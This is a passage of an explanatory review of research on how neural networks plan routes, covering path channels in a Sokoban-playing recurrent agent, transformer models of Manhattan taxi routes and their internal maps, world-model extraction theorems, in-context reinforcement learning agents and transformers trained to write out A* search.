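Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism by inspecting all 96 channels of a DRC in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that 59 store parts of future routes, and called these "path channels". A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels hold moves due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square at different times.

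The network updates these channels with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights, usually 3 by 3, that determines how a square and its neighbours affect the square's next value. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board. Routes develop as follows:

1. Kernels that read the picture raise the values of path channels near boxes and targets, which gives each route a beginning and an end.
2. Other kernels extend both pieces. A box pushed right from one square lands on the next, so a forward kernel copies the "box right" value one square to the right. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, so that the piece attached to a target grows towards a box. Weaker kernels pass values between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn.
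3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop a route from passing through them.
4. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along a route that has run into an obstacle. This erases the last stretch and lets another route grow.
5. If several directions compete at one square for a push that is due soon, each lowers the others' values, and the strongest survives.

Other channels then pick the agent's next step. The extension kernels also contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box will be after each push.

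To test whether path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier computation and let the network recompute their values from the picture. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the number by 41.3%.

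The researchers found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they had trained separately, and competition between directions in most of them. The agent sometimes switches between boxes to save walking, but nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the route it chooses for no apparent reason.

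### When the obvious route is blocked

In one 20-by-20 level, the network builds one piece of the route forward from the box and another backward from the target. The backward piece reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn left. Because this piece grows in reverse, going up means planning to push the box down, and turning left means planning to push it right.

The kernels for straight routes have larger weights than those for turns, so the piece continues upwards. It meets a wall, turns, and then meets a second wall, a dead end from which no box could arrive. The second wall produces a strong negative value, which spreads back along the route to the junction and weakens the "box down" value there. The "box right" value, which had been lower, is now higher. A new stretch grows until it meets the piece coming from the box, completing the route.

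Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values near the second wall positive. The dead-end path then stayed in the plan, and the network tried to join the two pieces through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when a planned push was fading next to a square with a negative value. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9% in the channels for moves due soon. The lower figure is expected, because the latter channels also use negative values to choose between competing directions.

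The agent can also change its plan after it has started to move. In one level built by Bush and colleagues, it planned to push a box straight down to a target. After its first move, the researchers placed a wall in the way. Over the next few moves, the probes showed the old route disappear and a new route left, down and right take its place. The paper shows four other levels in which the agent replanned successfully after a wall appeared.

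A wall that appears during play changes a connection in the level, which never happened in the agent's training. But the new wall appears in the network's input immediately, and the network has already learned to route boxes around walls, so it only has to discard the route in its memory. That is easier than the task of a rat that has to discover that an alley is closed.

The agent was less reliable when the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route. It changed its plan in three of the five levels shown. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. That would fit the competition between channels, in which an established route suppresses alternatives.

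### Boards larger than those in training

Boards larger than 10 by 10 are outside the DRC's trained range. The last part of the network only accepts a 10-by-10 grid, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout that uses the final layer to pick a move on a board of any size. With this change, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original limits. It followed a long zigzag alley on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much thinking time it had.

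The later study found that this happens because the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Suppose, to simplify, that each one-square step passes on 85% of the value. After 15 squares, only about 9% remains, which may be too little to connect with the other end of the route. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on at each step to 102%, so the values no longer fade.

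Multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, which the unmodified network had failed to solve at 30 by 30. Taufeeque and colleagues give the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4 in their main text, but their detailed account reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop with 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. In the illustration, a factor of 1.4 would make each step pass on 119%, so dead ends would grow too and become hard to erase.

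The largest boards therefore required different weights as well as more computing time, because training had adjusted the network's procedure to short routes.

### A search procedure stored in the weights

At first, it was unclear whether the DRC searches at all. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They had found no internal estimate of a plan's value, and the thinking time a level required did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

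The mechanism found in 2025 suggests why they missed it. The network compares pieces of routes square by square, so it may never compute a value for a whole plan. In a level with two equally good routes, both are active in the path channels until the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions involved, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence of search than the studies of look-ahead in chess networks provide, because it shows competing routes and the mechanism that selects one.

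The network chooses between routes crudely. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is usually the shortest because routes grow a little at a time. This doesn't rule it out as search, since breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outwards from the start at an even rate, also finds the shortest route by stopping at the first one that connects.

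The researchers go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, although whether its represented targets amount to a goal is a separate question.

Like the small transformers that learned to search graphs, the DRC combines stored skill with search. The kernels stored during training are the same on every level, and the network uses them to work out a route for the current one. A learned search can also be much faster than a conventional one, though less reliable. Guez and colleagues found that a nine-layer DRC, run once per move, solved 80% of the hardest set of levels in less than 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours.

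## A route-giving model when streets are closed

The Sokoban agent's input shows a new wall as soon as it appears. A network that gives directions from a list of past turns has no streets in its input, so it has to work out where it is from those turns. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on lists of turns for Manhattan taxi trips and then forced them off their routes.

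The only real data were the places where passengers got in and out of taxis in early 2014. Vafa and colleagues matched these to a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated the routes themselves. One set contains the shortest route for each trip. For a "noisy" set, they simulated traffic by adding a random delay to every street, on average as large as the street's length, and found the shortest routes again under 50 such patterns. The last set doesn't use the taxi trips and consists of random walks of up to 100 turns, each with its end point as the destination.

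Each network takes an origin, a destination and the turns so far, written as compass directions, and predicts the next turn. For origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Most of the turns these test trips needed had probably occurred in some training route. A training route of 38 turns, about the average, shows the right turn towards its destination from 38 different intersections. The 2.9 million shortest routes contain about 110 million such examples, while the map has only 21 million pairs of intersection and destination. The examples are unevenly spread, though, because taxis go to some places far more than others.

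### Forced turns

Vafa and colleagues simulated detours by replacing some of the turns the network proposed with other turns that the streets allowed. Each proposed turn had a fixed probability of being replaced. The replacement was a random legal turn or, in the "adversarial" version, the legal turn that the network rated least likely. A valid route of under 100 turns always remained. The table shows the percentage of trips that were still valid.

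| Training routes | Kind of detour | 0% of turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

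If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 32% of 38-turn trips meet at least one. The shortest-route network failed on 31% of trips at this rate of random detours, so a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. The standard errors are up to 5 percentage points, so the two figures match only roughly.

The test forces the network to turn off its route but leaves the street map unchanged. The network is like a driver who finds the road ahead shut, except that it gets no information about why it had to turn. It has to work out where the turn has taken it and how to continue from there. It doesn't need to correct its map, whereas a rat does when an alley closes.

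### Why random walks helped

Shortest routes cover only a few of the possible paths through a city. They never include a wrong turn, so when a network is trained on them, the list of turns after a detour is unlike anything in its training data, even if the taxi is at a familiar corner. In random walks every legal exit is equally likely, so to predict them well a network has to learn all the exits of every intersection and keep track of its position through loops and reversals. A forced turn may give this network a new sequence, but the sequence is made up of the same kinds of turns it was trained on.

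Vafa gives a similar explanation in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, using the board game Othello, where random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, an Othello network trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, while one trained on synthetic games completed 97%. One navigation network still worked when half its turns were replaced, so the article's claim that detours made all the navigation models fail is too strong.

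The networks also differed in size and amount of training data. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion parameters and 91 million training routes, while the shortest-route network had 89 million parameters and 2.9 million routes. Size can't be the main reason for the gap, because the noisy-route network was as large as the random-walk network and did no better than the shortest-route network. A later test in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) supports this. It repeated the harshest adversarial test and included a much smaller random-walk network, which by my count of its weights is about as large as the shortest-route network. The smaller random-walk network succeeded on 77.5% of trips, compared with 63.1% for the large one and none for the shortest-route network.

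The amount of data is harder to separate from its variety. There is usually only one shortest route between two points, so a set of shortest routes can't grow much beyond 21 million, no matter how many trips it is based on.

Researchers have also tried changing what the network learns to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest-route data to test networks trained to predict several turns at once. Beckmann and colleagues trained a small network on random walks to also predict its own next internal state. This raised its success under detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%, a far smaller difference than the choice of training routes made.

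### The map in the answers and the map in the network

Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, but this is weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

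They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. The shortest-route network treated such routes alike in 10% of cases, the noisy-route network in 5% and the random-walk network in 50%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the networks' routes. A program followed 6,400 generated routes along the real streets. Whenever a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a false street, placed so that the rest of the route stayed valid for as long as possible. Even for the random-walk network, the map included streets labelled north-west that left an intersection heading east, and streets that would have to pass above others. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much cleaner map. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the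 street map.

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the large random-walk network and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to get a characteristic pattern. Comparing new activations with these patterns identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time. Probes also predicted where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi didn't take, with 89% accuracy.

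To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another. They chose pairs of intersections that were both one turn from the destination but needed different turns. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the correct turn for the new intersection. It never made that turn without the change, and made it in 8% of cases when the researchers used patterns of random intersections.

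The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi's course over the next 12 turns was typically within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed it, 99.5% of turns were still legal, but on trips of 18 to 32 turns the share reaching the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The compass is a represented end in a limited sense, since it represents the destination's direction rather than the place itself.

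The network has a good map but draws a bad one because its patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of its activity and so overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. This happens mostly when a taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such moments made up 5.4% of the map-drawing test but accounted for 57% of the trips that left the streets. In training they made up 0.1%. Many forced turns in a row also put the taxi in this situation, although no single one does noticeable harm.

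Strengthening the correct position after every turn raised success in the harshest detour test from 63% to 72%. That supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of trips still failed, so either this correction is incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. The same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17% in the noisy-route one, though both had a working compass. This seems to conflict with the original study, where a trained probe found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both. The networks may encode position in a form that simple averages miss. Either way, they seem to represent direction and store many turns, but lack a map that stays reliable after a detour.

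### Extracting a map from either-or choices

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must have learned such a map if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible on every goal of up to n sub-goals. Besides the conditions on the environment already described, the proof assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

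Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to find out this number from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- flash its lamp first, then get through the door on at most k of 10 pushes
- sound its horn first, then get through on more than k of 10 pushes

The robot has to return to the door after each push. Its first action shows which way it has chosen, so we can stop there and test again with a different k.

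| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Perfect robot | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Horn | Horn |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Horn | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Lamp | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Lamp | Lamp |

The perfect robot switches from horn to lamp at k = 7, and dividing by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it can first switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

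A goal with ten attempts has 21 sub-goals (n = 21), so the theorem's bound on the error is 0.14 for the perfect robot and 0.20 for the other robot. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

Streets are a simpler case because a turn always leads to the same place, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. A single attempt is enough, since one of the two options is impossible and any agent with δ below 1 must choose the other.

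Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones. After the longest training, the average error was 0.034 for goals of depth 50. These agents planned with a learned model that the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but the claim that an agent trained without a model must acquire one rests on the proof.

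Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* allows policies that choose at random. Real agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) ties the guarantee for each transition to how well the agent does on goals that depend on that transition.

### Why the two results agree

The theorem is consistent with a network that gives excellent directions but has no coherent map, because the taxi networks accept only one kind of goal, reaching a single destination. An agent with unlimited time could meet every such goal without knowing any streets in advance, by trying them one after another until it arrived. This strategy fails on the either-or goals, because the first action commits the agent before it has explored anything.

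The shortest-route network also succeeded only on trips much like those in its training. The theorem requires an agent's failure rate to stay bounded over a large family of goals with several steps, whether or not the goals are familiar. An agent with a badly wrong map must exceed that bound for some of those goals. The shortest-route network failed on detours, which test for the same kind of breadth, although they aren't the multi-step goals in the theorem.

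The reverse inference doesn't hold. The random-walk network has a good map but still fails many detours because it loses track of its position. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may underestimate an agent's knowledge if the agent plans badly, and that probes may then succeed where the procedure fails.

The procedure also cannot detect search, because it would extract the same map from a robot that simulates ten pushes before choosing an action and from one that looks up the right first action in a huge table.

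The random-walk network seems to use its map without searching it. The map tracks the taxi's position and favours legal turns, and the compass favours turns towards the destination. None of the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues describe compares routes. On trips that needed 10 to 25 turns, the network's successful routes were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest. Much of the extra length came from imitating the random walks it had learned from, since adjusting one internal signal reduced the ratio to 1.26. Even the lower ratio is weak evidence of search, because a driver in a street grid who turns towards the destination at each corner will usually take a nearly shortest route.

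## Agents that adapt to a new maze or world from experience in context

The taxi networks stored a map of one city in their weights, and that map would be no use in another city. Researchers have also trained agents that explore an unfamiliar maze and do better on the next attempt, although their weights no longer change. This ability is called in-context reinforcement learning.

An agent can adapt in context because its history is part of its input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, call this input the context. It is mainly a record of earlier actions and their results, and it grows while the weights stay fixed. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. With an empty context, the network outputs "left". If the context includes an attempt in which the left branch was a dead end, the same weights can output "right".

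Under Run and Ding's definition, the context must contain evidence about the task, and the agent must choose better actions because of that evidence, so following a prompt is not enough.

### Three ways to train a learner

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used ordinary reinforcement learning but changed what counted as one attempt. They drew a maze M at random from a distribution ρ and let the agent run several episodes in it. A recurrent network kept its memory from one episode to the next and lost it only when the maze changed. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to maximize the reward from all the episodes together:

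$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The sum runs over every step of every episode in the same maze. Exploring in the first episode can therefore increase the sum, because the agent can then go straight to the target in the second. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes changes to the weights as slow learning and changes in the network's memory as fast adaptation.

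Duan and colleagues trained an agent on mazes of 5 by 5 squares, with two episodes in each. In new mazes of that size, its average successful path shortened from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. In 9-by-9 mazes it shortened from 180 to 152. But the second path was longer than the first in 8% of the small mazes and 29% of the large ones. The agent sometimes found the target and then, in the next episode, explored as if it had never found it. More episodes brought no further improvement, perhaps because training had never included more than two.

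Algorithm distillation replaces this trial and error with imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first random moves to its final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories by minimizing

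$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t\mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},o^{(n)}_t\big)$$

where n labels the task and h is the history up to the previous step. Since the actions in each history gradually improve, a network can predict them well only if it reproduces the improvement.

One test used a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, where the agent receives only its own coordinates and has to find an unmarked square that gives a reward. The distilled network learned to find it within its context. A network trained only on the moves of finished experts mostly failed to explore, because its training data contained no examples of learning. In a version with a hidden key and a hidden door, the distilled network needed a context spanning two to four episodes to learn almost as well as possible. Most of the combinations of key and door positions in this test were new to it, since it had trained on fewer than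 2,000 of the 6,561.

A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm can also learn from less experience than the algorithm needs. Laskin and colleagues found this when they kept only every tenth episode of a learner's history, so that each episode in the training data showed more improvement over the one before it.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learner altogether. In their method, decision pretraining, the network receives a sample of experience D from some task and a query state s, and learns to name the best action a\*:

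$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j}-\log M_\theta\big(a^{*}\mid s,D_j\big)\Big]$$

M_θ is the network and D_j is the first j steps of the experience, so the network trains with short records as well as long ones.

The trained network explores even though nothing in this objective rewards exploration. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that the network implicitly works out which tasks fit the record, picks one of them at random, and acts as would be best in that task. Imagine a dark room of 100 squares where the agent has visited 40 without finding a reward. The goal could be on any of the other 60, so the agent heads for one of those. Once it finds the reward, only one possible location remains, and it can go there directly. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of their method is equivalent to this procedure, which statisticians call posterior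 sampling, if the network fits its training distribution perfectly.

The network trained on 80 goal positions in such a room and was tested on the other 20. Random wandering had earned an average reward of 1.1. Given records of that wandering, the network earned 61.5. In another test, it was shown routes to two goals and combined parts of them into a route to a third. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the best action for every training task, although actions from another trained agent worked nearly as well.

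### A large test in a simulated world

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) scaled up the approach of Duan and colleagues. Their agent, AdA, has 353 million parameters in its single-player version and acts in simulated 3D rooms, which it sees from a first-person view. Each task has its own rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent can discover them only by trying things.

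An automatic curriculum picked training tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability from a pool of 25 billion. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the room returned to its starting state but AdA kept its memory. AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in this world, so AdA instead used a transformer, which can attend directly to stored activations from earlier moments.

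The team also designed 30 tasks by hand, kept them out of training, and gave them to both AdA and people. Both improved over repeated trials, and AdA's scores rose about as steeply as people's, or more steeply. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each improved than of which was better.

AdA failed a task that people solved, in which one object has to be used as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA had become good at discovering rules of a familiar form, which is a narrower skill than discovering whatever a new world requires.

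Run and Ding describe later work, including agents with longer contexts, agents that retrieve relevant episodes from a larger memory, and general models trained on big collections of decision tasks. They also include language-model agents when the results of earlier actions change later decisions.

AdA's behaviour can look like careful experimentation. In one task it tries different pairs of objects until one works, then repeats that combination more efficiently. Behaviour alone can't show whether AdA plans these attempts or follows a learned routine.

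### How a small network takes shortcuts

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for the mechanism in transformers with only three layers, using decision pretraining and two kinds of maze. The first was an open 5-by-5 grid. The reward moved from task to task, and each square had a new random code in place of its coordinates. The network received a record of a random walk, then the code of one square, and had to choose a move from there. The second was a branching maze with up to 127 places and a reward at the end of one branch.

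In the grid, the transformer usually performed near-perfectly after encountering the reward once. Q-learning did much worse, even when trained to convergence on the same record. In the branching maze, it had particular trouble with places that the walk had visited only after leaving the reward. Q-learning passes value back along the recorded direction of travel, so no value reaches those places, whereas the transformer had learned that a step can usually be reversed.

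The transformer also took shortcuts. Fang and Rajan gave it the record of a roundabout path to the reward and checked whether it took the shortest route, which often crossed squares missing from the record. It took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. The tests used two arrangements of start, goal and path, each repeated with 100 sets of codes, so they covered many appearances but only two detour shapes.

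A shortcut across new ground might come from stored values or from planning. Fang and Rajan found little sign of either.

If the network relied on values, its activity should contain a number that rises towards the goal. For a goal d moves away, the value is γ^d, where γ is the discount factor. In the branching maze, a probe could decode this value accurately only with a steep discount such as γ = 0.4. The value is then 0.4 one move from the goal and 0.06 three moves away, and further out it changes too little to guide the agent. In the grid, probes decoded values well, but they did even better when the researchers measured distance in a straight line instead of in moves. The network probably stored positions, from which a probe can compute something like a value.

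Memories of places near the start and the goal had the most influence on the network's move. Memories of the places in between had very little, and blocking access to them at the moment of decision did not make the choices worse. A network that planned a route at that moment should use those memories, so these results are evidence against planning then. But the network might have combined the memories earlier, while it processed the record.

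In the grid, the network seems to have built a coordinate system. By the second layer, probes could locate the current square to within one square and recover the angle to the goal. Attention in the first layer mostly linked memories of nearby squares, while the second layer linked more distant ones. Blocking the second layer's access to memories of squares near the current one or the goal made the network's choices worse. Fang and Rajan therefore propose that the network joins neighbouring steps into a map, computes the direction to the goal, and picks a move in that direction.

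This resembles the goal compass in the large taxi network. Fang and Rajan showed that the information is present and identified the memories the choice depends on. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence for the compass, though, because they did not change the angle to see whether the agent would turn.

Direction does not help in the branching maze, where only six places require a left or right turn, all on the path from the root to the reward. From almost anywhere else, the best move is back towards the root. The network used this regularity and, while processing the record, marked the memories on the path from root to reward. Probes first detected the mark in memories near the reward and far from it, then in later layers also in those between, as if the network had joined the steps into a path.

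To choose a move, the last layer needed only the memories of the current place. If those memories were marked, they also contained the information needed to choose left or right; otherwise, the network moved back towards the root by default. The layer's choices did not get worse when it could use only marked memories of the current place, but they did when it could use only unmarked ones.

The branching-maze network assembles a route in advance, without regard to where the agent will be when it has to move. It has no alternative routes to compare, because a tree has only one path from root to reward. This is closer to preparing a route ahead of time than to online search, even though the route is specific to a maze that is new to the network.

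### A wall across the direct line

The grid method would probably fail if a wall stood between the agent and the goal. Every grid in Fang and Rajan's experiment was open and had the same layout, so moving in the direction of the goal always helped. If the goal were four squares to the right and a wall blocked the second step, an agent that kept moving toward the goal would advance one square, then push against the wall and stay where it was. The record was complete before the agent moved, and the agent always took its top-rated action, so if the network chose "right" at the wall once, it would receive the same input again and choose "right" forever.

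Adding the failed pushes to the record might help, but in training pushes failed only at the outer edge, so nothing in training required the network to learn to go around an obstacle. Its estimates of distance would also be wrong, like those of a successor map after a link closes, because straight-line distance would no longer predict the number of moves.

Fang and Rajan did not test the network on a grid with a wall, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. The result would matter most for a network trained only on open grids, because training on grids with random walls would probably produce a different method, as training on branching mazes did. The shortcuts are good evidence that the network can work out the geometry of a new grid from experience, but they don't show that it can get around an obstacle in one.

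### A general learning rule in the weights

The methods in these mazes are fast because they exploit what all the training mazes have in common. A transformer can also implement a learning rule that assumes nothing about the layout. Liang and Lai (2026) proved this for SARSA in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates its values using the action the agent takes next, rather than the best available action.

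In their version, the value of an action is w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the situation and action, and w is a list of adjustable weights. These belong to the learner's current estimate and are part of the transformer's input, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. After n steps of experience, SARSA computes

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[r_{i+1}+\gamma\,w\cdot\varphi_{i+1}-w\cdot\varphi_i\big]\varphi_i$$

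The term in brackets is the error in the prediction made at step i. If a move turned out better than expected, the error is positive and the update raises the value of similar moves.

Attention suits this calculation because it multiplies pairs of inputs and adds up the results. In Liang and Lai's construction, one set of attention weights combines each recorded step with w to get the error in the bracket. Another set multiplies that error by αφ_i. Attention then averages over the steps and adds the result to w. A single layer does the whole update exactly. The agent uses the new w to choose its next moves, and those moves become the next input. A similar construction works for actor-critic methods, which store a policy and a value estimate separately.

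The proof that training finds these weights applies only if training starts close enough to them. In practice, Liang and Lai started from small random values in the relevant parts of the network and trained it to reproduce SARSA's updates in 5,000 random worlds. The learned weights matched the constructed ones apart from a harmless difference in scale.

Both the construction and this proof concern linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that most transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions. When Liang and Lai put softmax back, their small networks reached an average return of at most 0.14 in new worlds, compared with 0.40 for SARSA itself. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) shows that softmax transformers can estimate the value of a given policy in context, but does not extend this result to improving the policy. The proof therefore establishes that a transformer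 can contain a general learning rule, but it does not establish that AdA or a language model has one.

Liang and Lai also tested the trained network on a detour in a 3-by-3 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners and a cliff in the middle. Falling lost the agent one point and sent it back to the start. On one move in ten, a random action replaced the chosen one. The network had trained on worlds of nine places with random connections, never on a grid.

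| Controller | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 4.56 |
| SARSA | 4.56 |
| Best possible policy | 4.50 |
| Random moves | 52.84 |

The transformer found a safe path round the edge and matched the algorithm it had learned. The detour is easy, however. Two of the six shortest paths between opposite corners avoid the middle, and all six take four moves, so going round the cliff adds no moves. The agent also had 2,000 steps of practice before the test, in 100 updates of 20 steps each.

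That is a lot for nine squares, given that Fang and Rajan's grid network needed to reach the reward only once. But SARSA would also learn to get round a wall, given enough attempts, because it has no built-in assumption that the straight line is open. Much of a learned rule's speed comes from assumptions about the worlds it will be used in, and it is likely to fail where those assumptions are wrong.

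### When the record goes out of date

All these agents face a world that stays the same while they learn about it. Run and Ding's survey is about what happens when the world changes. If a door opens on 50 attempts and is locked on the next, the context contains 50 successes and one failure, and more successes from before the change would make the context more misleading.

The posterior-sampling account suggests that a network trained only on rooms with fixed goals could do badly when a goal moves. The network has learned that a goal, once found, stays in place. After the move, its record contains a reward at one square and a later visit to the same square without a reward. No room in training could have produced that record, so training has not taught the network any particular response to it. Training on rooms where goals sometimes move would make such records routine.

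Forgetting old experience solves only part of the problem, because an old record can become useful again. For example, a door that locks every night opens again in the morning. Run and Ding distinguish what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how directly the agent can observe it. The context also has limited room, so some part of the system has to select what to keep.

Most tests miss these difficulties because they measure whether an agent improves in a new task, not how fast it recovers when a familiar task changes partway through. Run and Ding recommend measuring that recovery directly, along with how far outdated records distort the agent's choices. Without such results, good scores on held-out mazes are weak evidence of how well an agent will cope when an alley closes after it has learned the maze.

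### Learning by mistakes that can't be undone

A stored learning rule is a third possibility between stored answers and search. It is a form of amortized competence because the rule is found during training, but the weights need not contain the route through any particular maze, and the rule need not compare predicted results when the agent acts. The resulting system can equally be described as one fixed policy over whole histories or as a training process that produces a new policy for each maze.

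Laskin and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned such a rule or only stored an answer. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options. The reward was usually under the odd-numbered options in training and the even-numbered ones in the test, so an agent that had only stored "choose an odd number" should have failed. The distilled network adapted to the change almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, and better than agents trained by the RL² method.

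The agent learns from its attempts, and some of those will fail. Suppose only one of three pairs of objects produces what the agent needs, and the objects in the other two pairs destroy each other when combined. If the room resets after each trial, the agent needs at most three trials. Without resets, an agent with no clue about the right pair fails permanently two times out of three, however well it learns. Search would not help, because no world model can predict the result of a rule the agent has never observed. The Sokoban agent can avoid a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable because it sees the whole board and the rules never change.

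In both training and testing, each of AdA's trials began with the objects back in place, so a wrong combination could ruin only the current trial. The team reported only the last trial's score, so earlier failures did not lower it. Where failures are permanent, an agent needs a safer source of information, such as a demonstration. AdA could use first-person demonstrations, and Laskin and colleagues' network improved faster when its context began with a more skilled example.

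Even in the small cliff walk, an agent that moves at random falls before it reaches the goal in six attempts out of seven. If the first fall were final, most untrained agents would never have a success to learn from.

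## Language models that write out their search and models trained to skip it

The agents in those mazes learn from real attempts, and some failures are permanent. A language model can make its mistakes in text first if it can predict what each action would lead to. It can write out a plan, find that it fails, go back and write out another before committing to an answer. Researchers have trained transformers to search this way. They have also trained them to reach the same answers with some or all of the text left out, which turns part of the search into stored skill.

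### Writing out a search for the shortest path

A\* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For every square n it reaches, it adds c(n), the length of the path from the start, and h(n), an estimate of the distance still to go. It always continues from the square with the lowest total. In a maze, the estimate is the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls.

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) ran A\* on random mazes, turned its steps into text, and trained transformers to reproduce that text followed by the shortest path. For one 3-by-3 maze, the text records a starting square with 0 moves made and an estimated 3 left, then a square with 1 made and 2 left, two squares with 2 made and 1 left, and finally the goal after 3 moves. In larger mazes, walls often make the estimate too low, so the text also includes squares that are not on the shortest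 path.

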